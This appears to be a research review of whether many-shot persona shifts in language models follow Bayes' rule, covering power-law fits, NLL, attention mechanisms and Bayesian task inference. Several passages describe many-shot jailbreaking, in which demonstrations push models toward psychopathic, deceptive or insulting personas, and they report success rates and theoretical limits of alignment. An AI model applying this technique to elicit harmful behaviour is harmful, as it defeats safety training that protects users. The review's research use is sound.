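# Do many-shot persona shifts follow Bayes' rule? Power laws, priors and likelihoods in in-context learning

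## Many-shot experiments and Bayes' rule

In-context learning is the process by which a large language model picks up a task from its prompt. The model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one) using weights, which are numbers set during training. When a prompt contains a few solved examples of a task, called *shots*, the model tends to solve the next case in the same way, although its weights don't change. Early experiments mostly used a handful of shots. As models became able to take in longer prompts, researchers went on to use dozens and then hundreds. In these many-shot experiments, they plot the probability of the demonstrated behaviour against the number of shots, n.

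The examples can demonstrate a character instead of a skill. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses *persona* for any character that a language model learns to simulate while learning to predict human text, whether a real person, a figure in a novel or a fictional robot. Further training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one chatbot users talk to. Examples alone can partly replace this training. The paper cites Askell and colleagues (2021), who made a rudimentary assistant out of a raw text predictor using only a prompt of fourteen conversations in which the Assistant behaves helpfully.

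Examples of a different character in the prompt make the model more likely to answer as that character would. Cem Anil and colleagues reported in 2024 that this increase follows a power law. Later papers fitted it with formulas based on Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability given new evidence. In this interpretation, the model starts with a probability for each persona and updates it with each answered question.

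### The questionnaires

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published the questionnaires behind many of these curves in 2022, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, used the public version, which covers 99 personas with 1,000 statements each, 500 that fit the persona and 500 that clash with it. For example, an agreeable persona endorses "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect" and rejects "I treat people coldly". The model answers only Yes or No to whether it would say each statement. Because of the even split, a model that drifted into always answering Yes would match the persona on only half the items, the same as guessing.

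To measure each point on the curve, experimenters show the model n statements with the persona's answers, add a new statement, and measure the probability that the model gives the persona's answer. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did this at 25 values of n between 0 and 128, with 100 random sequences of items for each setting. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. They picked five personas, including narcissism and moral nihilism, that they expected the model to start with a low probability of adopting and to adopt almost completely within 128 shots. Their main curves therefore show the whole transition but provide little information about personas that a model adopts slowly.

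In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested seven instruction-tuned models from 2024, with between one billion and 405 billion parameters, on three of the questionnaires. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of model and dataset, extended every prompt to the model's maximum length, and took a measurement at each shot. They discarded the last tenth of the data because many models perform worse near their maximum prompt length.

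Both teams average their results over many prompts. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits the averages better than the raw readings, and they compare this with findings in psychology that people who make errors individually can look optimal as a group. Some of the smoothness of many-shot curves probably comes from this averaging.

### Probabilities, NLL and log odds

An experimenter can estimate how likely a model is to give each answer by sampling many answers and counting them, or by reading the probability that the network assigns to each possible next token. Reading takes less compute and can agree closely with counting. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), the open model OLMo-7B answered each question of an opinion survey 100 times, and the shares of its answers closely matched the token probabilities, though this was only one model and one survey. However, some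 commercial services return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), which used ratings from 0 to 5, gave any missing rating the smallest probability on the returned list, and so slightly overstated that rating's probability. For a persona that starts at one in ten thousand, the same workaround could hide the lowest part of the curve.

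Many of the interesting behaviours start out rare, and negative log-likelihood (NLL) shows changes in their probability that sampling can miss. NLL is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the matching answer, so lower values mean fuller adoption. A probability of 0.0001 gives 9.2, 0.01 gives 4.6, 0.5 gives 0.69, and certainty gives 0. If a few dozen shots raise the probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the behaviour becomes a hundred times likelier and the NLL halves, but someone who samples 100 answers at each point can expect to see no matching answers before and about one after.

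A success rate based only on the model's top answer leaves out even more information. In Choi and Li's experiments, Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model, matched the persona on 65.5% of items with no examples and on 79.7% with three randomly chosen examples, while the average probability of its top answer exceeded 95% in both conditions. Even if the model had put 100% on every matching answer in the condition without examples, it would still have put about 86% on the wrong answer, on average, where it missed. On such an item, more examples could raise the probability of the matching answer from 0.05 to 0.45 without changing the success rate.

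NLL also obscures late progress, because it falls by only about 0.1 as the probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Averaging before taking the logarithm also gives a different result from averaging after. Two prompts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 have a mean probability of 0.45, which corresponds to an NLL of 0.80. The mean of their two NLLs is 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.03. A curve of mean NLL therefore mostly reflects the prompts where the probability is still low.

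Researchers often plot NLL against n with logarithmic scales on both axes. On such a log-log plot, a power law, NLL = C·n^(−α), is a straight line with slope −α, because ln NLL = ln C − α·ln n. With C = 4 and α = 0.5, the NLL halves each time the number of shots quadruples, from 4 at one shot to 2 at four and 1 at sixteen. If the NLL has a floor F that no number of shots removes, the line flattens towards the horizontal as n grows. If the NLL instead fell by a fixed fraction with each shot, the line would curve downwards more and more steeply. The plot can't show the zero-shot NLL, which is measured before any evidence is given, because zero has no logarithm.

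The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). They are symmetric around p = 0.5, where they equal 0, and reach −4.6 at 0.01 and +4.6 at 0.99. The sigmoid function turns log odds back into a probability. Because it is S-shaped, a quantity that rises linearly in log odds rises slowly in probability at first, quickly around 0.5, then slowly again. When p is small, log odds are almost exactly the negative of the NLL. As p approaches 1, log odds rise without limit while the NLL approaches zero.

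### Bayes' rule for two personas

Take a target persona T, say the agreeable character, and an alternative A, and let D stand for the demonstrations. The *prior* P(T) is the probability of the persona before any demonstration. The *likelihood* P(D | T) is the probability that this persona would have produced the demonstrations, and the *posterior* P(T | D) is the probability of the persona once they are in. Bayes' rule in odds form relates them:

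P(T | D) / P(A | D) = [P(T) / P(A)] × [P(D | T) / P(D | A)]

The last bracket is the *Bayes factor*, which measures how strongly the demonstrations favor one persona over the other. If each persona answers each question independently of the others, the Bayes factor is the product of the factors for the individual answers. Taking logarithms turns products into sums, so the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log Bayes factor. Bigelow and colleagues build their formula from this sum.

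Suppose the prior for T is 0.01, so the odds of T to A are 1 to 99. Suppose also that T gives the matching answer with probability 0.8 and A gives it with probability 0.2. Each matching answer then multiplies the odds by 4, so after n such answers they are 4ⁿ to 99.

| Shots | Log odds for T | Posterior of T | Probability of a matching answer next | NLL of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.58 |
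| 1 | −3.21 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 1.50 |
| 2 | −1.82 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 1.26 |
| 3 | −0.44 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 2.34 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 3.72 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.24 |

Each answer is equally strong evidence and raises the log odds by ln 4, or about 1.39, but the first raises the posterior by three percentage points and the fourth by thirty-three. T overtakes A after 4.60/1.39, or about 3.3, shots. With a lower prior, T would need more shots to overtake A, but each shot would still add the same amount to the log odds. A larger Bayes factor per answer would make the log odds rise faster.

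The posterior differs from the probability of a matching answer, and only the probability of a matching answer can be measured. In the example, a Bayesian who is sure of T still expects a matching answer only 80% of the time, so the NLL cannot fall below 0.22. Arora and colleagues keep the two quantities separate and write the probability of the next answer as an average over tasks, weighted by the posterior. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a persona always gives its own answer, which makes the measured probability equal to the posterior.

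Assuming only two personas is also a simplification. Choi and Li write the model's output as a mixture over a family of personas, while Bigelow and colleagues combine everything other than the target into a single alternative. If that alternative contains many personas, each matching answer also shifts weight within it towards those that resemble the target, so the Bayes factor per answer shrinks as the demonstrations go on.

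Evidence adds on the log-odds scale, so a model's shift can be measured separately from its starting point. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applies this to models that read the evidence on a scientific hypothesis piece by piece. It measures the change in log odds since the first forecast, which for an ideal Bayesian equals the log Bayes factor of everything read so far, whatever the prior. A large shift does not guarantee accurate forecasts. The most responsive model in that experiment, Qwen3 without its reasoning mode, also had the worst Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error.

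### What "updates like a Bayesian" means

Saying that a model follows Bayes' rule is a claim about its inputs and outputs. It is true if a single prior and set of likelihoods would give the same probabilities as the model for any demonstrations in the prompt. In the example, the order of the answers could then make no difference, and one contrary answer would exactly cancel one matching answer. A standard many-shot run tests neither consequence, because every answer in it matches the persona.

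The phrase does not describe the model's internal mechanism. In the example, the posterior is the sigmoid of −4.60 + 1.39·n. A circuit could compute this exactly by counting matching answers, multiplying the count by 1.39, subtracting 4.60 and applying a sigmoid, without any part that corresponds to a persona or a prior. The neuroscientist David Marr drew a similar distinction in 1982 between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs the algorithm. A behavioural claim about Bayesian updating belongs to the level of the problem.

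Arora and colleagues do not examine the model's internals. They call a Bayesian interpretation "compatible" with what real models do, but they do not claim to have proved it, because non-Bayesian formulas fit as well. Bigelow and colleagues go further by altering the network's internal activations, but they leave open how the network would carry out the inference and whether its method would resemble a known one such as Monte Carlo sampling.

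In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model reads text written in the voice of some role. Without a prompt that names the role, it assigns low probabilities to the opening tokens, but over the next several dozen tokens its predictions become nearly as good as they are with the right prompt. The paper's interpretation, which it labels speculative, is that the posterior moves from the Assistant to the role. A predictor that simply adapted to the style of recent text would show the same decline in surprise, so the result doesn't establish that the model is updating a posterior over roles.

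It is easy to check whether a model follows Bayes' rule when the experimenter knows the right answer. *BayesBench* (2026) has models estimate the bias of a coin from a series of flips, and the correct posterior follows from the set-up. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), small networks train on throws of biased dice drawn from a known distribution. The Bayesian forecast for each face of a V-sided die is then exactly the number of times it has come up plus one, divided by the number of throws plus V. Nobody has such a formula for the personas in a chatbot. The chatbot's prior for narcissism, for example, is unknown, so researchers who fit Bayesian formulas estimate both the prior and the likelihoods from the many-shot curve itself. That curve is smooth, and a few fitted numbers describe it well. Does its shape, or do those numbers, show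 that the model updates as Bayes' rule prescribes?

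## The power law as a general feature of in-context learning

Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), described their many-shot curves with a formula that has no term for a persona:

NLL = C·n^(−α) + F

C sets the height of the curve, the exponent α sets how quickly the NLL falls as shots accumulate, and F is the floor, which the researchers write as K. The formula fitted both models that were picking up a psychopathic character from a questionnaire and a model that was answering trivia questions. The researchers took this as some evidence that a shift towards a bad character uses the same mechanism as any other in-context learning. If so, persona curves are regular because in-context learning is regular in general, and explaining them doesn't require a prior over characters.

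### The measurements

The persona curves come from five yes/no questionnaires, on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, the belief that the ends justify the means, and the wish to acquire resources. They show the average NLL of the persona's answer on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. All five models date from 2023, so they are about three years old. Google's models are missing because Google did not offer the token probabilities the method needs.

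Around 128 shots were enough for all five models to adopt the persona's answers. On log-log axes, every curve became a straight line once there were enough shots, so the plain power law describes the later part of each curve better than the beginning. The NLL axis of the psychopathy plot runs from 10 down to 0.0001, which corresponds to probabilities from about one in 22,000 to 99.99%.

Counting answers would have hidden this line. When the shots showed replies to requests involving deception, Claude 2.0 gave the demonstrated kind of reply about 1% of the time with eight shots, 6% with 16, 37% with 64 and 73% with 205. These percentages stayed near zero and then rose sharply, while the NLL for the same category fell steadily from the first few shots. Four such categories had lines with similar slopes, although their content differed a great deal.

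How low the NLL can fall, its floor, depends on the length of the answer. A questionnaire answer is one word, so its NLL can fall almost to zero. A free reply has many tokens, and its NLL adds up the surprise at each one, including choices of wording that no number of examples could make predictable. In one data set, where the shots show an assistant insulting the user, the NLL is around 100 or more. Comparing exponents between the two kinds of data therefore makes sense only if the fit separates out the floor.

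### What the exponent implies

If F = 0, the model needs n = (C/L)^(1/α) shots to bring the NLL down to L. With α = 0.5 and L = 0.5 (which corresponds to a probability of about 0.61), it needs 8² = 64 shots if C = 4 and 16² = 256 if C = 8. Doubling C multiplies the number of shots by 2^(1/α) whatever the target, which is a factor of 4 at α = 0.5, 2 at α = 1 and 16 at α = 0.25.

A change in the exponent matters more. With C = 4 and α = 0.25, the same target takes 8⁴ = 4,096 shots instead of 64. A floor can matter just as much. With C = 4, α = 0.5 and F = 0.4, the shots have to bring the first term down to 0.1, which takes 1,600 of them, and with a floor of 0.5 no number is enough. Because the exponent has such a large effect, Anil and colleagues treat α as the speed of in-context learning and use the fitted line to forecast how long a prompt has to be. They also found that prompt formatting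 and safety training mostly changed C and not α.

### Ordinary tasks

The main evidence that the power law is general comes from six data sets unrelated to harmful behaviour. They are LogiQA (logic puzzles), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), Winogrande (sentences with an ambiguous pronoun), TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and CREAK (claims about well-known people and things). On all six, the NLL of the right answer fell roughly as a power law in the number of shots.

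Anil and colleagues ran these tests on the base model of Claude 2.0, the raw text predictor that Anthropic later trained into a chatbot. A base model has not been trained to play the Assistant, so the examples have less of a default character to overcome. The NLL still fell in the same way, which helps their argument. However, the persona curves come from finished chatbots, so the comparison changes both the model and the task.

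Similar curves appear outside question answering. Anil and colleagues cite Xiong and colleagues (2023), who found that a model's loss on ordinary text falls as a power law of the number of tokens it has already read. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, gave Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-13b long series of numbers generated by known rules. One series came from a Markov chain, a process that jumps between a few states with fixed probabilities. They drew the probabilities at random, so the model could not have memorised them, and measured the distance between the model's forecast for the next state and the true distribution. The distance fell roughly as a power law with the length of the series, as it did for a noisy version of the logistic map, a simple equation for population growth that behaves chaotically.

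In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the error clearly departed from a power law for two systems, Brownian motion and geometric Brownian motion, which never settle into a stable range. They attribute this to the lack of a stationary distribution. They also ran simple learning algorithms on the same series, including a bigram model, which predicts the next state by counting which states followed the current one earlier. Its loss curve resembled the language model's. Since an ordinary statistical estimator can produce this kind of curve, we can infer little from it about which estimator is being used.

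The same caution applies to the persona curves. A power law with three adjustable numbers can fit many smooth, falling curves between about two and 128 shots, and averaging over many prompts can turn curves of other shapes into something close to a power law. The pattern also appears on ordinary tasks, which rules out explanations that depend on something special about characters. Bayesian explanations remain possible, because a model could also be inferring which task it faces when it is given trivia or logic puzzles. Anil and colleagues don't claim to refute such explanations, and they cite theoretical work that assumes Bayesian inference over the prompt.

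The range of tasks studied is also narrower than the word "general" suggests. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* that research on many-shot scaling has mostly used tasks that need no reasoning. In their experiments with demonstrations that contained worked reasoning, a better ordering of 64 demonstrations raised accuracy on a mathematics task by up to 5.42 percentage points. The power law does not include order, because its only input is n, the number of demonstrations.

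### Larger models

Anil and colleagues also compared models of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, and fitted a power law to each one's results. Larger models needed fewer shots to reach a given probability and had larger exponents. On this evidence, increasing a model's size makes it learn faster from its prompt and start from a better position.

The appendix to the same paper complicates this. There the team used an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters and fitted a formula in both the number of shots n and the number of parameters N:

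NLL = C₁·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α₁) + C₂·(1 + N/N_c)^(−α₂)

The first term depends only on the number of shots and the second only on model size, so increasing model size lowers the floor but does not change the exponent for shots. This formula fitted TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but failed on the psychopathy questionnaire. The result that larger models learn faster therefore does not hold in the same way for every data set and formula, and personas may differ from ordinary tasks in this respect.

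A floor can also make the exponent appear to differ between models when it doesn't. Suppose a large and a small model both follow 4·n^(−0.5), but the small one has a floor of 1 added and the large one has none. Between 4 and 64 shots, the large model's NLL falls from 2 to 0.5, and the small model's falls from 3 to 1.5. Straight lines through these points on a log-log plot have slopes of −0.5 and −0.25, so anyone who ignored the floor would wrongly conclude that the large model learns twice as fast. The fitted formula includes a floor, but a fit can estimate it well only if the curve has begun to flatten.

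### How an attention head could produce a power law

To support the general claim, Anil and colleagues worked out two ways the attention mechanism itself could produce a power law. An attention head is a component that gathers information from earlier tokens. It scores each earlier position, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the vectors at those positions.

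Their toy model has three stages. Given the prompt "banana→yellow, grass→green, blood→red, sky→", early layers collect the information about each example at its last token, the colour word. A single head in a middle layer then attends equally to all these tokens and passes the average of their vectors to the end of the prompt. This average is the only information about the examples that the later layers use to answer the final question. Earlier research on prompts of about ten shots had found similar vectors that appear to encode the task.

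An *induction head* is a simpler case. It attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token and copies them. In a sequence such as "a a a a", a head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came before it, and the induction head attends to the positions where that token matches the current one.

**Averaging out noise.** Let vᵢ be the vector that the head would output if it attended only to shot i. With n shots it outputs the average

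h_n = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_n)/n

The shots are random draws, so the vᵢ vary around some mean v. Let f(h) be the probability that the rest of the network gives the demonstrated answer when the head outputs h. For simplicity, we treat h as a single number whose variance is s² when there is one shot.

1. The average h_n has mean v and variance s²/n.
2. Close to v, a Taylor expansion gives f(h_n) ≈ f(v) + f′(v)·(h_n − v) + ½·f″(v)·(h_n − v)².
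3. Averaged over many random prompts, the term in f′ disappears, because positive and negative errors cancel. The squared error averages s²/n.
4. The expected probability is therefore about f(v) + f″(v)·s²/(2n).

For vectors, a matrix of second derivatives replaces f″, but the dependence on n stays the same. The paper leaves out the factor of ½, which doesn't affect the exponent. The gap between the probability and its limit f(v) shrinks as 1/n, a power law with exponent 1. The NLL approaches its own limit at the same rate, as long as f(v) is above zero.

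For example, suppose the limit is 0.9 and the correction is −0.4/n. The probability is 0.86 at 10 shots, 0.88 at 20 and 0.89 at 40. The NLL is 0.151, 0.128 and 0.117, against a floor of 0.105. The distance from the floor roughly halves with each doubling of n, from 0.046 to 0.022 to 0.011.

In this mechanism, each shot contributes the right vector on average, and more shots only reduce the noise in that average. This fits a task that the model performs unreliably after one example. The mechanism seems less able to explain a chatbot that strongly resists a persona at first, because nothing in the calculation represents the default behaviour that the examples have to displace.

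**Diluting the start token.** The other mechanism does include such a default. Language models usually see a special token at the start of the text, and heads always give it some attention. Suppose that its score is lower than each shot's score by δ. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so the start token receives e^(−δ) units of attention for every unit that a shot receives. Write n_c for e^(−δ), and v₀ for the vector that the start token contributes. Leaving aside the noise in the shots, the head outputs

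h_n = [n_c/(n + n_c)]·v₀ + [n/(n + n_c)]·v

As n grows, the start token's share of the attention shrinks approximately as n_c/n. The head's output approaches v at that rate, and the probability and the NLL approach their limits at the same rate, again with exponent 1. If the start token scores 3 higher than a shot (δ = −3), n_c is about 20, so the start token holds half of the attention at 20 shots and a tenth at 180.

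Neither calculation contains a set of personas, a probability for each one, or a likelihood of the answers under each. The power law comes from averaging. But the start token does behave somewhat like a prior, since it counts as n_c imaginary shots of default behaviour that the real shots gradually outnumber. The Bayesian forecast for a biased die has the same form, because it adds one imaginary throw for each face. A Bayesian estimator and a diluted average can therefore be the same computation.

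A clear weakness of both mechanisms is that they imply the NLL approaches its floor with exponent 1 whatever the size of the model, while Anil and colleagues report exponents that grow with size. Dilution may still be compatible with some of the measured exponents. On a log-log plot of the distance from the floor, its slope at n shots is about −n/(n + n_c), which moves gradually from 0 to −1, so a fit over a few dozen shots can return almost any exponent between 0 and 1. Anil and colleagues left it to future work to test whether real models contain heads that behave this way.

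### The missing plateau

Arora and colleagues object that the toy model "must not capture the real mechanism" because it yields only a plain power law, which levels off only when n is large. Formulas that also level off when n is small fit real models better.

The plain form fails at zero shots. As n approaches zero, n^(−α) grows without limit, so the formula gives the behaviour a probability of zero before the first example, whereas real models give it a small but positive probability. Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as a measure of the zero-shot probability, but in their formula C + F is the NLL at one shot.

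Their own appendix offers a remedy, the *bounded power law*:

NLL = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + F

At zero shots the NLL is C + F. While n is much smaller than n_c, extra shots make little difference. Once n is much larger than n_c, the formula approaches a plain power law with intercept C·n_c^α. The table compares a bounded law (C = 4, n_c = 8, α = 0.5, no floor) with the plain law it approaches.

| Shots | Bounded: 4·(1 + n/8)^(−0.5) | Plain: 11.3·n^(−0.5) |
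|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | infinite |
| 1 | 3.77 | 11.31 |
| 4 | 3.27 | 5.66 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 4.00 |
| 32 | 1.79 | 2.00 |
| 128 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The bounded and unbounded power laws are almost the same at 128 shots but differ by a factor of three at one shot. The plateau also makes the exponent look smaller than it is. On log-log axes, a straight line through the bounded values at 4 and 32 shots has a slope of −0.29, although α is 0.5. Two models with the same α but different values of n_c would therefore seem to learn at different speeds over this range, which could also help explain the model-size result.

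Anil and colleagues found that the bounded form described the psychopathy curves of their older models accurately even at small n. They gave no derivation for it, and they noted that it might fit better because it has one more parameter. Arora and colleagues' fits suggest that this caution was justified. Across their seven Gemma and Llama models from 2024, the bounded form had an average NRMSE of 0.1637 and the plain form 0.1675. The bounded form did better on six of the seven models, but the average gain was about 2%, and most of their comparisons between formulas were not statistically significant. They also trained small networks on synthetic text, fitted each formula to the first 5% of the curve and tested it on the rest. The bounded form's error was 0.1138, almost twice the plain form's 0.0621. The extra parameter, which bends the start of the curve, apparently makes forecasts from a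 few shots less reliable.

Their objection therefore holds for the plain formula but is too strong when applied to the mechanisms behind it. The noise-averaging calculation is an approximation for large n, so it does not cover the first few shots. The start-token calculation does level off at small n, because the start token's share, n_c/(n + n_c), equals 1/(1 + n/n_c), which is the bounded power law with α = 1. Anil and colleagues do not draw this connection, but it gives a possible derivation of the bounded form for that exponent. The objection still holds in one respect, since neither mechanism explains a plateau together with an exponent other than 1.

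### Replications and newer models

Most attempts to reproduce the persona and behaviour curves have used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, measured the NLL of the demonstrated behaviour from 0 to 48 shots, with 100 target questions at each step, and again found a power law. The replication is not fully independent, because Panickssery also co-wrote the original paper. Prompts were limited to 8,192 tokens, and Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the slope might change with more shots, although the original experiments showed no such change into the hundreds.

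Ackerman and Panickssery found shallow slopes. On the insults data set, the slope of log NLL against log shots was −0.013, which means an exponent below 0.05 whichever of the usual logarithm bases they used. The toy mechanisms would give an exponent of 1. Much of the gap is probably due to the length of the answers, since a straight-line fit to whole replies mixes the part of the NLL that the shots can change with the floor, which they can't. Ackerman and Panickssery also found that some fine-tuning flattened the slope, contrary to the earlier result.

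Bigelow and colleagues reproduced the questionnaire curves on the same Llama model and tested two other 2024 models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The curves are S-shaped when plotted as probabilities. They also tested a task without a persona, in which the model had to learn that the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for financial news had swapped meanings. These experiments confirm that the rise is regular in models a year newer than Claude 2.0. Bigelow and colleagues describe the same rise with an equation for log odds, so the experiments don't favor Anil and colleagues' formula over other descriptions.

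Nobody appears to have published a power-law fit of NLL against shots for a model released in 2025 or 2026. The newer many-shot experiments report accuracy, and their gains are uneven. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), going from 8 to 512 shots improved accuracy by about 4.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and about 1.8% for its o3-mini, which got worse between 64 and 512 shots. The paper's own model, trained specially for such prompts, gained more than 15%. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), tasks with open-ended answers kept improving from 4 to 128 shots, but Qwen2.5-7B went from the best of the tested models to the worst on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, ran five small open models on MNLI and two similar tests, and found that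 a few representative examples often worked as well as many or better.

Small gains in accuracy are compatible with a power law, because the NLL can keep falling while the top answer stays the same. Declines in accuracy are harder to reconcile with one, because the formula's NLL can only fall as n grows when C and α are positive. If a model's accuracy drops with more shots, either its NLL is still improving or it does not follow the power law. We would need token probabilities to tell which, and none of these experiments reports an NLL curve.

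## The case for Bayesian inference over tasks

The power law began as a description of measured curves, while the Bayesian account began as an attempt to explain why a network that has only learned to predict the next word can pick up a task from examples. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that because training documents come from many sources, a good predictor has to work out which source it is reading, and it can use the same skill on a prompt. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them as the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference. Arora and colleagues later turned the idea into a formula for the many-shot curve.

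### Inferring the source of a document

Short encyclopedia biographies tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that has recognised such a text can predict what kind of word comes next. Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that sets this pattern a *concept*. In their theory, every training document starts with a random draw of a concept θ from a prior p(θ). A hidden Markov model (HMM) then produces the words by moving at random between hidden states and emitting a token at each step. The concept sets the probability of each move.

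Now take a prompt with the examples "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". An ideal predictor doesn't know the concept, so it averages over all of them:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) · p(θ | prompt) dθ

All the learning happens in the second factor, the posterior. As examples accumulate, it concentrates on the concept they share, and the forecast moves towards what that concept predicts, here "Polish".

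But prompts differ from training documents. In a biography, "German" is followed by an occupation, not another person's name, so a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is improbable. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the classic result on how posteriors concentrate, doesn't cover this mismatch, so Xie and colleagues proved their own version.

1. Let θ* be the concept behind the examples. For any other concept θ, define r(θ) as the log of p(prompt | θ)/p(prompt | θ*), divided by the number of examples n.
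2. In the average over concepts, the weight of θ relative to θ* is the ratio of their priors times exp(n·r(θ)).
3. If r(θ) settles at a negative number, this weight shrinks exponentially. At r = −0.5, the factor is 0.0067 after ten examples and 0.000045 after twenty.
4. r(θ) ends up negative if each example carries enough information to tell θ* from θ. The measure of this information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio in favor of the true source, added up over the tokens of the example. It has to exceed a cost that comes from the unnatural joins between examples.

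The penalty doesn't grow with the length of an example, so longer examples make the condition easier to meet. If the condition holds for every rival concept, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as n grows without limit. The theorem assumes that the network has learned the training distribution perfectly and that θ* is one of the concepts in it. It doesn't give the probability of the right answer after a finite number of shots, such as sixteen.

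In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) make a similar assumption, that a model's output is a mixture of components that behave differently. They prove that a long enough prompt can bring out any sufficiently distinct component with a prior above zero, and that the sufficient length grows only with the logarithm of one over that prior.

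### The GINC data

Nobody knows the concepts behind the text that trains a commercial model, so Xie and colleagues made an artificial language with known concepts, the Generative IN-Context learning dataset (GINC). Each hidden state combines an entity, which plays the role of Einstein, with a property, which plays the role of nationality. A table of ten entities and ten properties gives the made-up token for each combination. Entities change slowly and properties quickly, as in a text that gives several facts about one person. Five concepts share this table and differ only in the order in which properties tend to follow one another.

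The researchers trained small networks on 1,000 documents totaling about ten million tokens. They then gave the networks prompts with 0 to 64 examples, each three to ten tokens long, and checked whether each network's top answer was the most likely token under the concept behind the examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts.

Changes to the training data gave more specific support. When the training text came from a single concept, more examples made no difference, since the network had no reason to learn to infer concepts. Training on random text that contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens didn't produce in-context learning either, so variety alone was not enough. The networks also failed on prompts from five concepts that were absent from training. This fits Bayes' rule, under which no evidence can raise a prior of zero. If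 chatbots work the same way, examples can only move them to characters that their training text made possible.

Other GINC results fit the theory less well. When Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four examples, accuracy varied by 10–40% between orders of the same examples. In the proof, each example contributes roughly its own factor to the likelihood, so order should matter little. Network design also made a large difference. With 64 examples of ten tokens and the smallest vocabulary, a 16-layer transformer reached 84.7% accuracy, while an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, reached 95.8%. The two networks predicted ordinary GINC text almost equally well, with losses of 1.33 and 1.35. If in-context learning followed directly from good prediction of the training text, they should have scored about the same. Xie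 and colleagues leave the effects of size and design as open questions.

### From Bayes' rule to a curve

To model the whole curve, Arora and colleagues simplified the theory by treating each example as a single symbol and ignoring the tokens inside it. A model then consists of a list of tasks T₁ to T_M, a prior ρₘ for each task, and the probability of each possible example under each task. In the persona case, one task could be answering as a narcissist and another answering as someone who isn't one.

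1. After a prompt D with n examples, Bayes' rule gives each task the posterior P(Tₘ | D) = ρₘ·P(D | Tₘ) / Σⱼ ρⱼ·P(D | Tⱼ).
2. Each task produces its examples independently, so P(D | Tₘ) is the product of the probabilities of the n examples.
3. Suppose that all n examples are identical and that task m gives this example the probability Pₘ. The product is then Pₘⁿ.
4. The probability of seeing the same example next is the average of the Pₘ, weighted by the posteriors. The weighting adds one more factor of Pₘ to each term on top:

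p(n) = Σₘ ρₘ·Pₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σₘ ρₘ·Pₘⁿ

The earlier two-persona example had priors of 0.01 and 0.99 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. For four shots, the formula gives (0.01·0.8⁵ + 0.99·0.2⁵)/(0.01·0.8⁴ + 0.99·0.2⁴), which is 0.00359/0.00568, or 0.63. Updating one answer at a time gave the same value.

The derivation depends on the assumption that the examples are identical. The experimenters want an average over many random prompts, and the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. If the examples are identical, only one prompt is possible, so no averaging is needed. Real questionnaires contain many different statements, and some answers separate two personas much better than others. Different prompts therefore reach the tipping point after different numbers of shots, and the average curve rises more gradually than the curve for a single prompt.

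"Identical" also can't mean word for word, but the assumption is more plausible if it means that every example is equally informative about the task. Xie and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 passages with the last word missing. Its accuracy was 69.8% with five short examples, 69.6% with the same five repeated twice, and 71.4% with ten different ones. The differences are small, but they suggest that a copy adds little or nothing, whereas under the formula it would count as new evidence.

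### The practical version

With M tasks, the formula needs M² probabilities, one for each task's examples under each task, plus M priors. Five tasks require 30 numbers. Only the five probabilities that tasks assign to their own examples can be read fairly directly from the data, because the curves level off at those values. Another 20 are the probabilities that tasks assign to each other's examples, and a fit can adjust them to match noise.

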